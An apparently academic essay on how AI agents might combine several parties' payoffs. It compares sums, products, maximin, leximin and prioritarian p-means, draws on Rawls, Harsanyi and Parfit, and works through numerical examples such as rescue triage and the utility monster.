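Diminishing returns don't always lead to equal shares. If the first person gets twice as much welfare as the second from any given amount, total welfare is highest when the first gets \$80 and the second gets \$20. This looks perverse if the second person gets less out of money because of a disability. Some goods also have increasing returns over part of their range. If half a course of antibiotics cures nobody, an agent with one course should give all of it to one patient.

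Caradonna and Raines give an example in which measuring losses in money rather than another unit changes which of two taxes does less harm. Three households have incomes of 1, 1 and 2, and the richest spends most of its income on the first of two goods. A tax on either good would raise the same revenue. If the same proportional cut in consumption counts equally for every household, taxing the first good does less harm (0.65 against 0.88). If the planner instead converts each loss into money at a fixed set of reference prices, taxing the second good does less harm (1.31 against 1.55).

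### Scaling everyone from 0 to 1

A popular fix, which economists call relative utilitarianism, is to rescale each party's payoffs so that its worst option scores 0 and its best scores 1, and then add them up. Multiplying one party's original payoffs by ten, or adding ten to them, then has no effect on the result. Peitler and Schlag derive two versions from axioms. One sets the scale using only the available options, and the other uses every option that could conceivably arise.

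With the menu version, options that nobody wants can change the result. If X and Y are the only options, each party scores its favourite 1 and the other 0, so X and Y tie. Add a third option worth (0, 0), and X wins by 1.4 to 1.375. If the third option is worth (0, 1) instead, Y wins by 1.375 to 1. Neither addition is better than X for anyone. Arrow objected to relative utilitarianism on this ground. The objection matters in practice for an agent that lists its own options, because its choice may depend on which bad options it happened to include.

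The menu version also ignores how much is at stake. Peitler and Schlag borrow an example from Pearce in which a planner must choose between two outcomes for five children. In one, four children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. In the other, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth recovers. On a scale that covers only these two outcomes, one toy counts for as much as a life and the first outcome wins by four to one. If the scale also covers outcomes in which one of the other children dies, the extra toy counts for almost nothing and the second outcome wins. That result seems clearly right, but the wider scale requires somebody to decide which outcomes count as possible.

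A wide scale has another problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with expensive tastes. Someone content with cheap food reaches the top of their scale at little expense, while someone satisfied only by caviar needs caviar to reach the top of theirs. The rule treats the two as equally well off when each is at the top, so the second person's taste gives them a larger claim on resources.

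Scaling people's weights before averaging them, as *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* does, also requires choosing whether to make each person's weights sum to 1 or to give their vector of weights length 1. Both scalings produce the same ranking for one person, as the paper says, but they give different averages. Suppose one person cares only about the first feature and another cares equally about the first and second. In the average, the first feature counts 3 times as much as the second if each person's weights sum to 1, and about 2.4 times as much if each vector has length 1.

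### The utility monster

Robert Nozick's utility monster is a being that converts resources into wellbeing more efficiently than ordinary people, with no upper limit. Chappell (2021) reports in *Negative Utility Monsters* that many people regard it as a damning counterexample to utilitarianism. Suppose the monster gets 10 units of wellbeing from each loaf of bread, an ordinary person gets 1, and there are 100 loaves to divide between them. An agent that maximises the sum of their wellbeing gives the monster all 100 loaves. An agent that maximises the product gives each 50, and a maximin agent gives the monster about 9.

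Derek Parfit questioned whether the utility monster is coherent, since its life would have to be better than any we can imagine. There is plausibly a limit to how well a single life can go. If so, benefits to one being could never outweigh great harms to a great many. Chappell adds that our intuitions may reverse if the monster starts out in massive suffering. Sacrificing a lot to relieve it then seems much less absurd, although the two cases count the same in the sum.

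These are good replies on behalf of total welfare, but they don't help a program that adds up payoffs, because a payoff is only a number and has no natural limit. A designer can create a utility monster by accident, by recording one party's payoffs in cents and everyone else's in dollars.

### Exaggerated reports

If the agent has to ask the parties for their payoffs, they have reasons to lie. In the original example, the sum picks X. If the second party multiplies its reported payoffs by ten, the sum picks Y, and that party gets 2.5 instead of 1. This lie doesn't change which option the product picks. But the second party can subtract 0.9 from both its payoffs, in effect claiming that X is barely better for it than no agreement. The product is then 0.4 for X and 2.4 for Y, so it picks Y. Under maximin, a party can gain by understating its payoffs. Maximin picks Y if both parties are honest,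 but the first party can get X by dividing its reported payoffs by ten.

Scaling payoffs from 0 to 1 stops parties from inflating all their payoffs, but they can still exaggerate the differences between options. When the third option is worth (0, 0), X wins narrowly, but if the second party claims that X is worth nothing to it, Y wins by 1.375 to 1.

Asking parties only for rankings doesn't remove the incentive to misreport. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, any rule that picks a single winner from every possible set of rankings, and allows at least three different winners, either has a dictator or sometimes rewards a false ranking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, successful lying takes knowledge of other people's preferences and computing power that voters usually lack. That is less reassuring when the parties have software agents to work out their reports.

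Another idea is to collect grades and use the median, since an extreme grade moves the median no further than a moderate one on the same side. People who want the collective grade to be close to their own then do best by grading honestly. But they can again gain by lying when the grades decide which option wins. The grades must also mean the same thing to everyone, so using the median doesn't solve the problem of comparison.

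### Whose payoffs count

An agent also needs a list of parties. Leaving a party off gives it a weight of zero, and listing it more than once multiplies its influence. Suppose the second party is software and is listed as ten identical copies. The sum switches to Y, just as it did when that party's payoffs rose tenfold. The product also switches to Y, even though a change of unit doesn't affect its ranking, because it now includes the second party's payoff ten times. X still scores 4, but Y scores more than 14,000. Only maximin is unaffected by copying.

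In *GTAlign* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes out a table of payoffs for itself and its user before answering. The table covers vague and detailed questions, and three kinds of response: a direct answer, a clarifying question, or an answer with a follow-up question. The model then picks a response from the table. Its training reward is $\sqrt{UL}$, where $U$ is "user welfare" and $L$ is "LLM welfare", so maximising the reward means maximising the product $UL$.

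Both quantities rate the model's output rather than how anyone's life goes. User welfare gives a weight of 0.5 to the quality of the answer, 0.2 to suitable length and 0.3 to keeping the reasoning short. LLM welfare gives 0.4 to answer quality, 0.2 to length, 0.2 to correct formatting and 0.2 to the quality of the payoff table. LLM welfare therefore measures how well the model does what its developers want, and would be the same whether or not the model had any welfare. Answer quality counts towards both scores, so the two parties have much less to disagree about than a reader might expect from the word "welfare".

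Zhu and colleagues defend the product on the grounds that it treats the parties symmetrically, rises when either gains, and falls to zero when either gets nothing, so that training cannot ignore one side. The sum fails the third condition. But other formulas meet all three, including the harmonic mean, $2UL/(U+L)$, so these conditions don't single out the product. The third condition also gives little protection here, because a perfect answer guarantees $L$ at least 0.4 and $U$ at least 0.5, and either score can reach zero only if the answer is worthless.

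Their experiments compared this reward with an equally weighted sum and with each score alone, on mathematics, writing, ambiguous questions and safety. Training on the product raised $\sqrt{UL}$, the quantity being optimised, by 7.2% on average over the alternatives. The same model also achieved a higher *sum* than the model trained on the sum, on all four kinds of task (1.03 against 0.92 for mathematics), so training on the sum had evidently not maximised it. The product was a better training signal in this experiment, but that is no evidence that it is the better moral criterion.

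On three of the four kinds of task, user welfare was higher when training counted only user welfare than when it also counted the model's score. On safety, for example, it was 0.75 against 0.62. Human raters preferred the model trained on the product to one that had only imitated good answers, giving them 4.15 and 3.73 out of 5. They did not rate the models trained on the sum or on user welfare alone.

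The method is also inconsistent. The paper describes the model as choosing the response with the highest geometric mean of payoffs, but the objective in the training prompt is to maximise their sum. The prompt uses a scale from about −5 to 5, and negative payoffs would make the product in a geometric mean meaningless.

A company can also edit the payoff table while the model is running. For customers who pay by the token (a short piece of text), it subtracts the cost of tokens from the user's payoffs. For subscribers, it subtracts the cost from the model's payoffs, so the model stands in for the company. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a company could rewrite the table to favour its own profits. They reply that auditors can inspect the table, and that the product of the payoffs approaches zero if the model neglects the user's welfare. The first reply is reasonable if the company lets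 auditors see the table. The second fails if the company also sets the zero point of the user's payoffs, because it can then add a constant to them that keeps the product well above zero however badly the user fares.

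## Maximin, equality and the claims of the worst off

The philosophical support for maximin comes mostly from Rawls, though his own principle is much narrower. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) sets out principles for the basic structure of a society, the major institutions that distribute rights, duties and the benefits of cooperation. Equal basic liberties come first, followed by fair equality of opportunity, which requires positions to be open to all. Subject to both, the difference principle requires social and economic inequalities to work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Gustafsson (2018) points out in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance* that the difference principle also ranks below a duty to save enough for later generations.

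Rawls illustrates the difference principle with entrepreneurs and unskilled workers. People born into the entrepreneurial class have better prospects, and the principle allows this only if removing the advantage would make the workers' prospects even worse, for example because the hope of profit leads to investment that raises wages. He compares the primary goods that typical members of large groups can expect over their lives. Philosophers still disagree about how much of the law the principle covers. Freeman (2024), in *A Response to David Blankfein-Tabachnick & Kevin A. Kordana, on Rawlsian Contractualism*, applies it to much of property and contract law, but not to all of tort law, which deals with compensation for wrongs such as injuries.

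Most of this disappears when a designer tells an agent to maximise the lowest payoff. Suppose an agent assigns shifts in a warehouse, and each worker's payoff is the day's pay minus a penalty for tiring work. On Tuesday the lowest payoff may belong to a well-paid supervisor having a bad day, and the agent will rearrange everyone's shifts to help. If stopping workers from quitting would raise the lowest payoff, the agent will stop them. Rawls would forbid that before comparing anyone's income. His principle also applies to the system of wages and contracts, not to a single day's shifts. And he denies that social justice is about dividing a given stock of something among given individuals, which is what many maximin agents do.

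### Choosing without knowing one's place

In his best-known argument, Rawls imagines people who must agree on principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their class, their talents or what they will want from life. He calls this situation the original position. They want to do well for themselves, but they can't favour their own group because they don't know which group that is.

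Under the maximin rule, one chooses the option whose worst outcome is best. Rawls treats this as a rule of thumb for special circumstances, in which the chooser can't estimate probabilities, cares little about gains above the minimum that the rule guarantees, and would find the worst results of the other options intolerable. He argues that the original position comes close to meeting all these conditions, because the veil of ignorance hides the probabilities, his principles guarantee a satisfactory minimum, and maximising utility might sometimes justify serfdom or serious losses of liberty.

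Rawls disagrees here with Harsanyi, whose observer assumes an equal chance of being each person. Rawls accepts that equal chances would be reasonable if the parties used probabilities at all, but he objects to their using probabilities that have no evidence behind them. With equal chances, Harsanyi's observer chose A (12, 10, 1) over B (10, 7, 3) and C (5, 5, 5). The observer would choose C only if they thought the chance of ending up worst off was about 64% or more, with the remaining chance split equally between the other two places.

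The other two conditions don't really separate Rawls from Harsanyi, because a utility function can reflect both how little someone cares about gains above a minimum and how much they dread falling below it. Suppose the payoffs are amounts of primary goods, and that having 1 is intolerable (utility 0), having 5 is nearly as good as anyone could want (0.9), and having 10 or 12 is only slightly better (1). Then A's average utility is 0.67 and C's is 0.9, so Harsanyi's observer also prefers C to A.

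Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, argues that nobody can avoid using probabilities. Suppose he offers you a choice between \$100 if a certain candidate wins an election and \$100 if that candidate loses. You would be foolish to refuse both bets, and whichever you take, you act as if its chance of paying were at least one half. (A strict maximin chooser has no reason to take either bet, because the worst outcome is getting nothing whether they bet or not.) In the same way, he argues, someone who follows maximin in the original position acts as if they were almost certain to be the worst-off person.

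This argument seems right, but it doesn't show that the chances must be equal. Harsanyi relies on the principle of indifference for that, which assigns equal probabilities when there is no evidence either way. He also suggests reading the equal chances as a moral requirement to give everyone's interests the same initial weight. On that reading, the dispute is about what impartiality requires. Moehler (2018) interprets it this way in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, taking Rawls's model to represent autonomy and reciprocity as well as impartiality, and Harsanyi's to represent an impersonal point of view.

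The earlier pair of coin tosses showed that maximising the expected minimum can favour a prospect that nobody prefers. Gustafsson uses a stronger case to raise an objection that works even if Rawls is right about probabilities. The rule chooses institutions that give Alice and Bob 2 each for certain over institutions that give them an even chance of (5, 1) or (1, 5), from which each would expect 3. People behind the veil can therefore see that the rule is bad for them whoever they turn out to be, without assigning any probability to being Alice. An agent that maximises the lowest *expectation* chooses the second set of institutions, even though somebody will then end up with 1. This is closer to Rawls, whose principle concerns expectations.

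Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, calls the maximin criterion for distributions and the maximin rule for choices under uncertainty "two very different things", and offers reasons for the criterion that don't depend on the rule. He later presented the difference principle as an example of reciprocity among people who cooperate. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, also defends it by reciprocity, but of a more personal kind, which considers whether particular individuals are better or worse off than they could have been. These arguments are less vulnerable to Harsanyi's criticism, but they are harder to apply to an agent that distributes goods its recipients did nothing to produce.

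### Harsanyi's patients

Harsanyi also attacked the difference principle with a medical example. Two patients are critically ill with pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic to treat one. One patient is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain several months of life from the drug. According to Harsanyi, the difference principle implies that the drug should go to the cancer patient, who is worse off, while utilitarianism and common sense imply that it should go to the otherwise healthy patient.

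Whether maximin has this result depends on what the payoffs measure. Suppose both patients are 40 and the healthy one would live to 80. If payoffs count further years of life, treating the healthy patient gives (40, 0) and treating the cancer patient gives about (0, 0.3). The minimum is 0 either way, and leximin breaks the tie in favour of the healthy patient. Harsanyi's argument requires the cancer patient to be worse off whoever gets the drug. If payoffs cover whole lives, and the cancer has already done harm equivalent to losing five years, the options are (80, 35) and (40, 35.3). Maximin then favours treating the cancer patient, who gains less than four months, although the healthy patient loses 40 years.

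Harsanyi's other example avoids this complication. A society can spend a surplus on teaching higher mathematics to someone with exceptional talent and a passion for the subject, or on training a person with a severe mental disability, who might learn little more than how to tie their shoelaces. The second person is worse off either way, so the difference principle requires spending the surplus on the training. Rawls thought that choosing by the size of the benefit would treat the loser as a mere means. Harsanyi replied that denying someone a resource is not the same as using them, and that if it were, the mathematician could make the same complaint.

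In 1974 Rawls answered that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", not meant for a doctor's treatment of patients or a university's treatment of students. Harsanyi called this a "singularly inept defense". He argued that a country must also decide whether scarce medical resources should go to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill, and he asked how many people must be involved before the principles of morality change.

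This is a little unfair to Rawls, whose restriction concerns institutions rather than the number of people affected. But a health service is a major institution, so he still needs to answer the enlarged example. He could say that the least advantaged are those with the fewest primary social goods, which don't include health, but then his principle gives a health service little guidance. His reply doesn't help someone designing an AI agent to allocate doses or tutoring, because these are the small-scale decisions for which he said maximin was unsuitable.

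### A penny against a billion dollars

Rawls himself raised the most obvious numerical objection, that it seems extraordinary for the justice of giving the better off another billion dollars to depend on whether the worst off gain or lose a penny. Suppose an agent can either raise one party's payoff from 1 to 1.01 or raise the payoffs of 10,000 others from 2 to 100 each. An agent following maximin would choose the first option, for a total gain of 0.01, over the second, for a total gain of 980,000.

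Rawls answers that the difference principle is not meant for such abstract possibilities. In a competitive economy with equal liberties and open positions, he expects higher rewards at the top to pay for training and encourage effort, which improves the position of the worst off, up to a point. He also thinks that gains are often "chain-connected", meaning that an advantage for the top group that helps the bottom group also helps everyone in between. Under these conditions, a move towards what the difference principle requires also raises the average. Arrow likewise thought that Rawls's position did not differ sharply from a modest version of utilitarianism. But he added, in a remark that Harsanyi quotes, that maximin would have unacceptable consequences in a world where the two really differed.

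An AI agent may well work in a setting where gains to the best off do not reach the worst off, as when it divides a fixed stock of apples or schedules a queue of patients. Rawls's answer depends on facts about economies, much as the utilitarian claim that slavery would not maximise happiness depends on facts about happiness.

Leximin helps only when the worst-off party gets exactly the same under both options. If that party could gain a millionth of a unit, leximin still chooses the same option as maximin, even if the other 10,000 would do far better under the alternative. This is a practical problem as well as a moral one, since agents usually have to estimate payoffs, and a tiny error in one estimate could decide what happens to everyone else. A designer could tell the agent to ignore differences below 0.1. But then 100 successive decisions could each lower the worst-off party's payoff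 by 0.05, for a total loss of 5, and the agent would ignore each reduction because it fell below the threshold.

Comparing groups, as Rawls does, works better in this example. If the agent maximises the average payoff of the worst-off tenth, it compares about 2 with about 99.9 and helps the 10,000. But a single party in a terrible position hardly affects the average. The original objection also applies again if everyone in the bottom tenth has 1 and could gain 0.01.

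### Levelling down

The equality criterion has a different problem, because it ignores how well off anyone is. It ties D (3, 3, 3) with C and ranks D above B, even though the first party gets 7 less in D than in B, the second gets 4 less, and the third gets the same.

Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, named this the Levelling Down Objection. If inequality is bad in itself, blinding everyone who can see would be better in one way, even if it did nothing for people who are already blind. Many people find that impossible to believe. The objection applies to those who think inequality makes outcomes worse. Others want equal shares only because unequal treatment is unjust, and they can say there is a reason to remove inequality only when doing so helps the worse off. But they may then have no objection to inequalities that nobody caused.

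Egalitarians usually reply that equality is one value among several. Larry Temkin, whom Parfit quotes, accepts that a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is, but denies that we should blind anybody. Parfit describes a moderate view of this kind, on which raising half of a population from 100 to 200 while the rest stay at 100 is an improvement on balance, because the benefits outweigh the inequality. But if the other half falls from 100 to 70, the change may make things worse on this view, even though the winners gain more than three times what the losers lose.

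Parfit (2012) argues that moderate egalitarians don't escape the levelling-down objection, since a moral theory can be wrong about which facts count in favour of an outcome even if its overall ranking is right. Temkin replies that an outcome can be bad without being bad for anyone, as when the worst murderers fare better than saints. In his 1995 lecture, Parfit treats the objection as having great force but not as decisive, which seems right. But an agent acts on its overall ranking, so the more pressing problem for its designer is how much weight to give equality.

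Leaving this to intuition can produce contradictions. Wei (2026), in *Measure of Morality*, considers (5, 9), (6, 6) and (6, 7). It is tempting to prefer (6, 6) to (5, 9) because it is equal, (6, 7) to (6, 6) because someone gains and nobody loses, and (5, 9) to (6, 7) because neither is equal and 14 is more than 13. These preferences go round in a circle. A formula avoids this, for example one that subtracts a multiple of the gap from the total:

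$$x_1 + x_2 - \lambda\,|x_1 - x_2|$$

If $\lambda$ is between 0.5 and 1, the agent ranks (6, 7) first, then (6, 6), then (5, 9). If $\lambda$ is above 1, the agent prefers (6, 6) to (6, 7) and would destroy the seventh unit if it could. When the penalty adds up all the gaps, this danger grows with the number of parties. With eleven parties, giving the richest another unit widens ten gaps, so the agent would prefer to prevent it at any $\lambda$ above 0.1.

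The measure of inequality matters too. Wei asks whether (10, 10, 10, 1) or (10, 1, 1, 1) is more unequal. The gaps between pairs add up to 27 in both cases, but the Gini coefficient is 0.22 for the first and 0.52 for the second because the second has a smaller total. Yet the first may be especially bad in one way, because one party bears the whole disadvantage.

### Equality or priority

Parfit suggested that many people who think they value equality really hold what he called the Priority View, on which benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. He compared this to people high on a mountain, who find it harder to breathe whether or not anyone else is lower down. Likewise, a benefit to someone badly off matters just as much if nobody else is better off, so on this view there is nothing good about levelling down.

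Egalitarians and prioritarians can agree about a case for different reasons. Parfit imagines a world whose two halves don't know of each other's existence. Either half the people are at 100 and half at 200, or everyone is at 140. An egalitarian may prefer the equal distribution because inequality is bad in itself. A prioritarian may prefer it because gains of 40 for people at 100 can matter more than losses of 60 for people at 200. This difference affects what an agent needs to know. If they discover a third group at 300, an egalitarian agent has another inequality to consider, but a prioritarian agent has the same reason as before to help the people at 100.

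Rawls is hard to classify. Parfit found three different answers in *A Theory of Justice* to whether it is good to make one of two equally well-off people better off when the other gains nothing. Rawls prefers equality in one passage, treats the two outcomes as equally just in a diagram, and implies in a later passage that the gain is an improvement. Maximin matches the diagram and leximin matches the later passage, which Parfit takes to be Rawls's real view. On that reading, the difference principle looks like an extreme form of priority for the worse off.

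But if only absolute levels matter, it is hard to see why the smallest gain to the worst-off group should outweigh any gain to everyone else. Parfit thinks Rawls needs equality to explain this. He adopts Brian Barry's suggestion that we start from equal shares, because nobody deserves their natural talents, and then allow only inequalities that are not worse for the worst off. This gives the worst-off group a veto. In *Equality, priority or what?*, Temkin (2003) also argues that priority is no substitute for equality.

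### The hardest case in a rescue

Suppose an agent directs a rescue team after an earthquake and has ten hours of the team's time. One person is trapped deep under a building and has a 5% chance of survival, which ten hours of digging would raise to 15%. Five others each have a 40% chance, which two hours of work per person would raise to 90%.

An agent that maximises expected survivors sends the team to help the five and leaves the buried person, who is the hardest to save, because it expects 4.55 survivors that way and 2.15 if the team digs. A maximin agent that treats each person's chance of survival as their payoff sends the team to dig, because the lowest chance is then 15% instead of 5%. A leximin agent does the same. If more time became available, both of these agents would keep the team digging until the buried person's chance reached 40% or stopped rising.

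The result reverses if each person's payoff is the actual outcome, 1 for survival and 0 for death. The lowest payoff is then 1 only if everyone survives. If the chances are independent, the probability of that is about 3% when the team helps the five and 0.15% when it digs, so an agent that maximises the expected minimum also abandons the hardest case. "Maximise the minimum" is therefore incomplete until the designer specifies whether it applies to chances or to results.

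Someone with an equal chance of being any of the six would want the team to help the five, since their own chance of survival would be 76% instead of 36%. People who live in remote or badly built places have less reason to agree, because they know they are likely to be the hardest case every time and so can't expect to benefit from this policy. Maximising the lowest chance of survival protects them, but only while the team can still help. If digging can't raise the buried person's chance above 5%, the minimum is 5% whatever the team does, and a plain maximin agent has no reason to rescue anyone, whereas a leximin agent sends the team to the other five.

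## Priority to the worse off, products of payoffs and welfare floors

An agent that follows maximin gives up any gain to other parties for the slightest gain to the worst off. An agent that maximises the sum gives the worst off no special consideration. One formula covers both of these rules and a whole range between them. Suppose that all payoffs are positive, and pick a number $g$, zero or higher. The agent ranks outcomes by

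$$W = \sum_i \frac{x_i^{1-g}}{1-g}$$

and uses $\sum_i \log x_i$ when $g = 1$, where the fraction is undefined. At $g = 0$, $W$ is the sum of payoffs, and at $g = 1$ it is Nash welfare. As $g$ grows, the lowest payoff dominates and the ranking approaches maximin. For A (12, 10, 1), B (10, 7, 3) and C (5, 5, 5), the scores are:

| $g$ | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 20 | 15 | A |
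| 0.5 | 15.25 | 15.08 | 13.42 | A |
| 1 | 4.79 | 5.35 | 4.83 | B |
| 2 | −1.18 | −0.58 | −0.60 | B |
| 3 | −0.51 | −0.07 | −0.06 | C |

Only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The choice changes from A to B when $g$ is about 0.57, and from B to C when it is about 2.31. However high $g$ is, B ranks above D (3, 3, 3), whereas plain maximin ranks the two equally.

Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, write the same family as "p-means", with $p = 1 - g$. A p-mean averages the payoffs after raising each to the power $p$, then takes the $p$-th root. The root doesn't change the ranking of outcomes, but it makes the score equal to the payoff that would be just as good if everyone had it. At $g = 2$, A is as good as a payoff of 2.5 for everyone, B as good as 5.2 and C as good as 5.

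### Priority as an exchange rate

With $g$ above zero, the formula is a version of prioritarianism. Alexandrie (2023), in *Must Prioritarians be Antiegalitarian?*, defines a prioritarian ranking as one that adds up $f(x_i)$ for some function $f$ that always rises, but rises more slowly as payoffs grow. Given a few background conditions, such as that it doesn't matter who holds which position, this is equivalent to accepting two principles. The Pigou-Dalton principle is that an outcome improves when a better-off party transfers some of its payoff to a worse-off party that still has less than the giver afterwards. Separability, a premise of Harsanyi's third argument, is that unaffected parties make no difference to the ranking. The plain sum of payoffs fails Pigou-Dalton, a penalty on gaps fails separability, and maximin fails both.

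The number $g$ sets how much more a gain counts when it goes to a worse-off party. A small gain to a party with payoff $x$ raises $W$ by $x^{-g}$ per unit, so if one party has twice as much as another, a gain to the poorer one counts $2^g$ times as much, which is twice as much at $g = 1$, four times at $g = 2$ and eight times at $g = 3$. An agent with $g = 2$ would therefore take a little from the richer party to help the poorer one even if nearly three quarters of it were lost in the transfer.

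Such an agent avoids the worst results of maximin. In the earlier choice between raising one party from 1 to 1.01 and raising 10,000 others from 2 to 100 each, it helps the 10,000 unless $g$ is above about 17. It also gives the utility monster only 24 of the 100 loaves at $g = 2$. Whenever $g$ is above 1, there is a limit to how much a gain to one party can count. At $g = 2$, for example, raising a party from 1 to any height counts for no more than raising another from 0.5 to 1.

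The payoffs do not determine $g$. Parfit admitted that the Priority View does not specify how much priority the worse off should get. To decide when large benefits to the better off outweigh smaller ones to the worse off, he wrote, "we must simply use our judgement". Someone still has to make that judgement when choosing $g$, although a formula makes it explicit and applies it consistently.

The choice of $g$ also depends on what the payoffs measure. Parfit drew a parallel between two kinds of diminishing returns. Extra resources usually add less and less to a person's welfare, and on the Priority View extra welfare has less and less moral importance. When payoffs are sums of money, $g$ combines the two. If welfare is the square root of a person's dollars, a utilitarian who cares only about total welfare will want the agent to apply $g = 0.5$ to dollars. A prioritarian who applies $g = 2$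 to welfare will want $g = 1.5$ for dollars. So a designer who picks $g = 0.5$ for money may be giving no priority to the worse off.

The designer must also choose the period over which to judge who is worse off. Parfit imagined a choice between treating a painful illness that sometimes afflicts the rich and paying for seaside holidays for the poor. The rich patients are worse off during the illness, but the poor are worse off over their lifetimes. An agent that compares payoffs separately each day will favour treating the illness, while one that compares lifetime totals may favour the holidays.

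Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, show how $g$ can change an AI assistant's behaviour. Their assistant can ask a user about some preferences and guess the rest. Asking takes the user's time, while guessing favours people with common tastes. They tested the assistant on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. It had to work out whether each kind was among a person's top two. A user's payoff was 10, minus 0.3 for each question and 1 for each wrong guess.

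With $g = 0$, the best number of questions was 4. It rose to 9 at $g = 5$ and to 10 at $g = 10$. Asking about all ten kinds gives every user 7. After four questions, a user gets 8.8 if all the guesses are right but 6.8 or less if two or more are wrong, so a high $g$ favours asking everything. In the theoretical model of Park and colleagues, however, each question takes as much from a user's payoff as a correct guess adds, so asking everything leaves everyone with zero. As $g$, the concern for the worst off, increases in that model, the best number of questions can rise at first but eventually falls back to none.

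Small changes in the parameter can lead to very different policies, so Kim and colleagues offer decision-makers a short menu of policies instead of asking them for a number. For every $g$ from zero to infinity, at least one policy on the menu must achieve a chosen fraction of the best possible p-mean. They computed a three-policy menu that guarantees 60% for a health programme that could contact only some of its beneficiaries at a time. Among A, B and C, B alone also guarantees 60%, and B and C together guarantee 87%. The 60% guarantee is rather loose, since B leaves the third party with 3 when it could have had 5. But a menu lets people compare actual consequences, which seems easier than judging whether $g$ should be 1 or 2.

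A fixed $g$ also means that multiplying everyone's payoffs by the same factor never changes the ranking, which people may want to reject. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026), which deals with triage and similar tradeoffs, considers rules without this property. Under one of its axioms, an unequal outcome that is better than an equal one remains better when all payoffs shrink in proportion. An agent could then choose (5, 5, 5) over (12, 10, 1) but choose (1.2, 1, 0.1) over (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). This makes sense in a severe shortage, when equal shares may be too small to help anyone. Under another axiom, the unequal outcome remains better when all payoffs grow in proportion, so aversion to inequality can be strongest when everyone has little. That may suit goods such as food, where a small share could keep somebody alive.

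### Multiplying payoffs

Nash welfare, the case $g = 1$, is the most popular of the intermediate rules, partly because it compares proportional gains. Moving from B to A raises the first party's payoff by 20% and the second's by 43%, but lowers the third's by 67%, so the percentages add up to −4. Moving from B to C changes the payoffs by −50%, −29% and +67%, which add up to −12. An outcome has the highest product of payoffs if moving to any alternative gives a total of zero or less. Engineers first used the rule to share out capacity in communication networks.

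Another attraction is that the parties' payoffs need no common unit. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022) point out in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that designers therefore don't have to tune the relative scales of different users' rewards.

In one example, a delivery company's agent maximises completed deliveries and neglects some locations. The engineers increase the reward for deliveries there, and the agent neglects other locations instead. Adjusting the weight on each location's payoff may never fix this. Suppose the agent can choose among three policies for two locations, with payoffs of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). If the weights add up to 1, one of the first two policies always scores at least 5, while (4, 4) scores 4, so no weighted sum selects the balanced policy. Multiplying the two payoffs does select it, because its product is 16 and the others'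 products are 0. Researchers have used the product as an objective in reinforcement learning and in training language models.

If one party gets nothing whatever the agent does, the product of payoffs is zero for every outcome, so maximising it gives the agent no reason to help anyone else. Designers sometimes add a small constant to each payoff, but then the constant can decide the result. For example, adding 0.1 to every payoff in (0, 10, 10) and (1, 3, 3) gives products of 10.2 and 10.6, so the second outcome ranks higher. Adding 0.2 gives 20.8 and 12.3, so the first ranks higher. The product is also meaningless when payoffs are negative.

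Even when all payoffs are positive, the ranking by product depends on where zero is set. Adding 3 to every payoff in A, B and C makes A and B tie with a product of 780. Adding any larger constant puts A first, and as the constant grows, the ranking approaches the ranking by sum. Choosing the zero point therefore influences the ranking much as choosing $g$ does.

Bargaining theory usually measures each party's gain from the payoff it would get without an agreement, but this choice of zero point is also open to dispute. Suppose two parties are dividing 10 units, and without an agreement the first would get 4 and the second nothing. If the first party's share is $x$, the product of their gains is $(x-4)(10-x)$, which is highest when the first party gets 7 and the second gets 3. This is a plausible prediction of what two negotiators would accept, but it is harder to defend as an impartial division,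 because the first party gets more only because it has a better fallback. An agent that maximised the product of their final payoffs would give them 5 each.

### Priority for chances or for results

All these rules are ambiguous when the agent is uncertain about the results. Suppose it can give two parties 4 each for certain, or toss a coin between (9, 1) and (1, 9). If it multiplies expected payoffs, the toss scores 5 × 5 = 25 and the certain option scores 4 × 4 = 16. If it multiplies realised payoffs, the toss scores only 9 however the coin lands, so the certain option scores higher.

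The same choice arises for any prioritarian function $f$. Ex-ante prioritarianism applies $f$ to each person's expected payoff. Ex-post prioritarianism applies it to the actual payoffs in each possible state of the world, $s$, and then averages over the states:

$$V_{\text{ante}} = \sum_i f\Big(\sum_s p_s\, x_{is}\Big) \qquad\qquad V_{\text{post}} = \sum_s p_s \sum_i f(x_{is})$$

McCarthy argues that the Priority View fails on ethical and conceptual grounds, and says that early discussions of it mostly did not mention risk.

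Fan and colleagues chose to judge fairness by realised payoffs rather than expected ones. In their example, one policy gives two users either (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, while another gives each of them slightly less than 0.5. The first does better on expected payoffs, although one user gets nothing every time. They wanted to avoid calling a policy fair when it is unfair in every run and balances out only on average.

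This choice makes the computation much harder. Finding the best policy for realised Nash welfare includes, as a special case, dividing indivisible goods among people to maximise the product of their payoffs. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best answer. The problem is tractable with expected payoffs, because the agent can use lotteries to divide what it can't physically split. The agent also needs a memory, as an assistant that buys dessert for a household has to know who got their favourite last week. The algorithm of Fan and colleagues keeps a running total for each user and picks the action with the best combination of past and predicted rewards. In two simulated environments, it achieved higher Nash welfare than the best weighted sum, a random mixture of policies or a version of itself without the memory.

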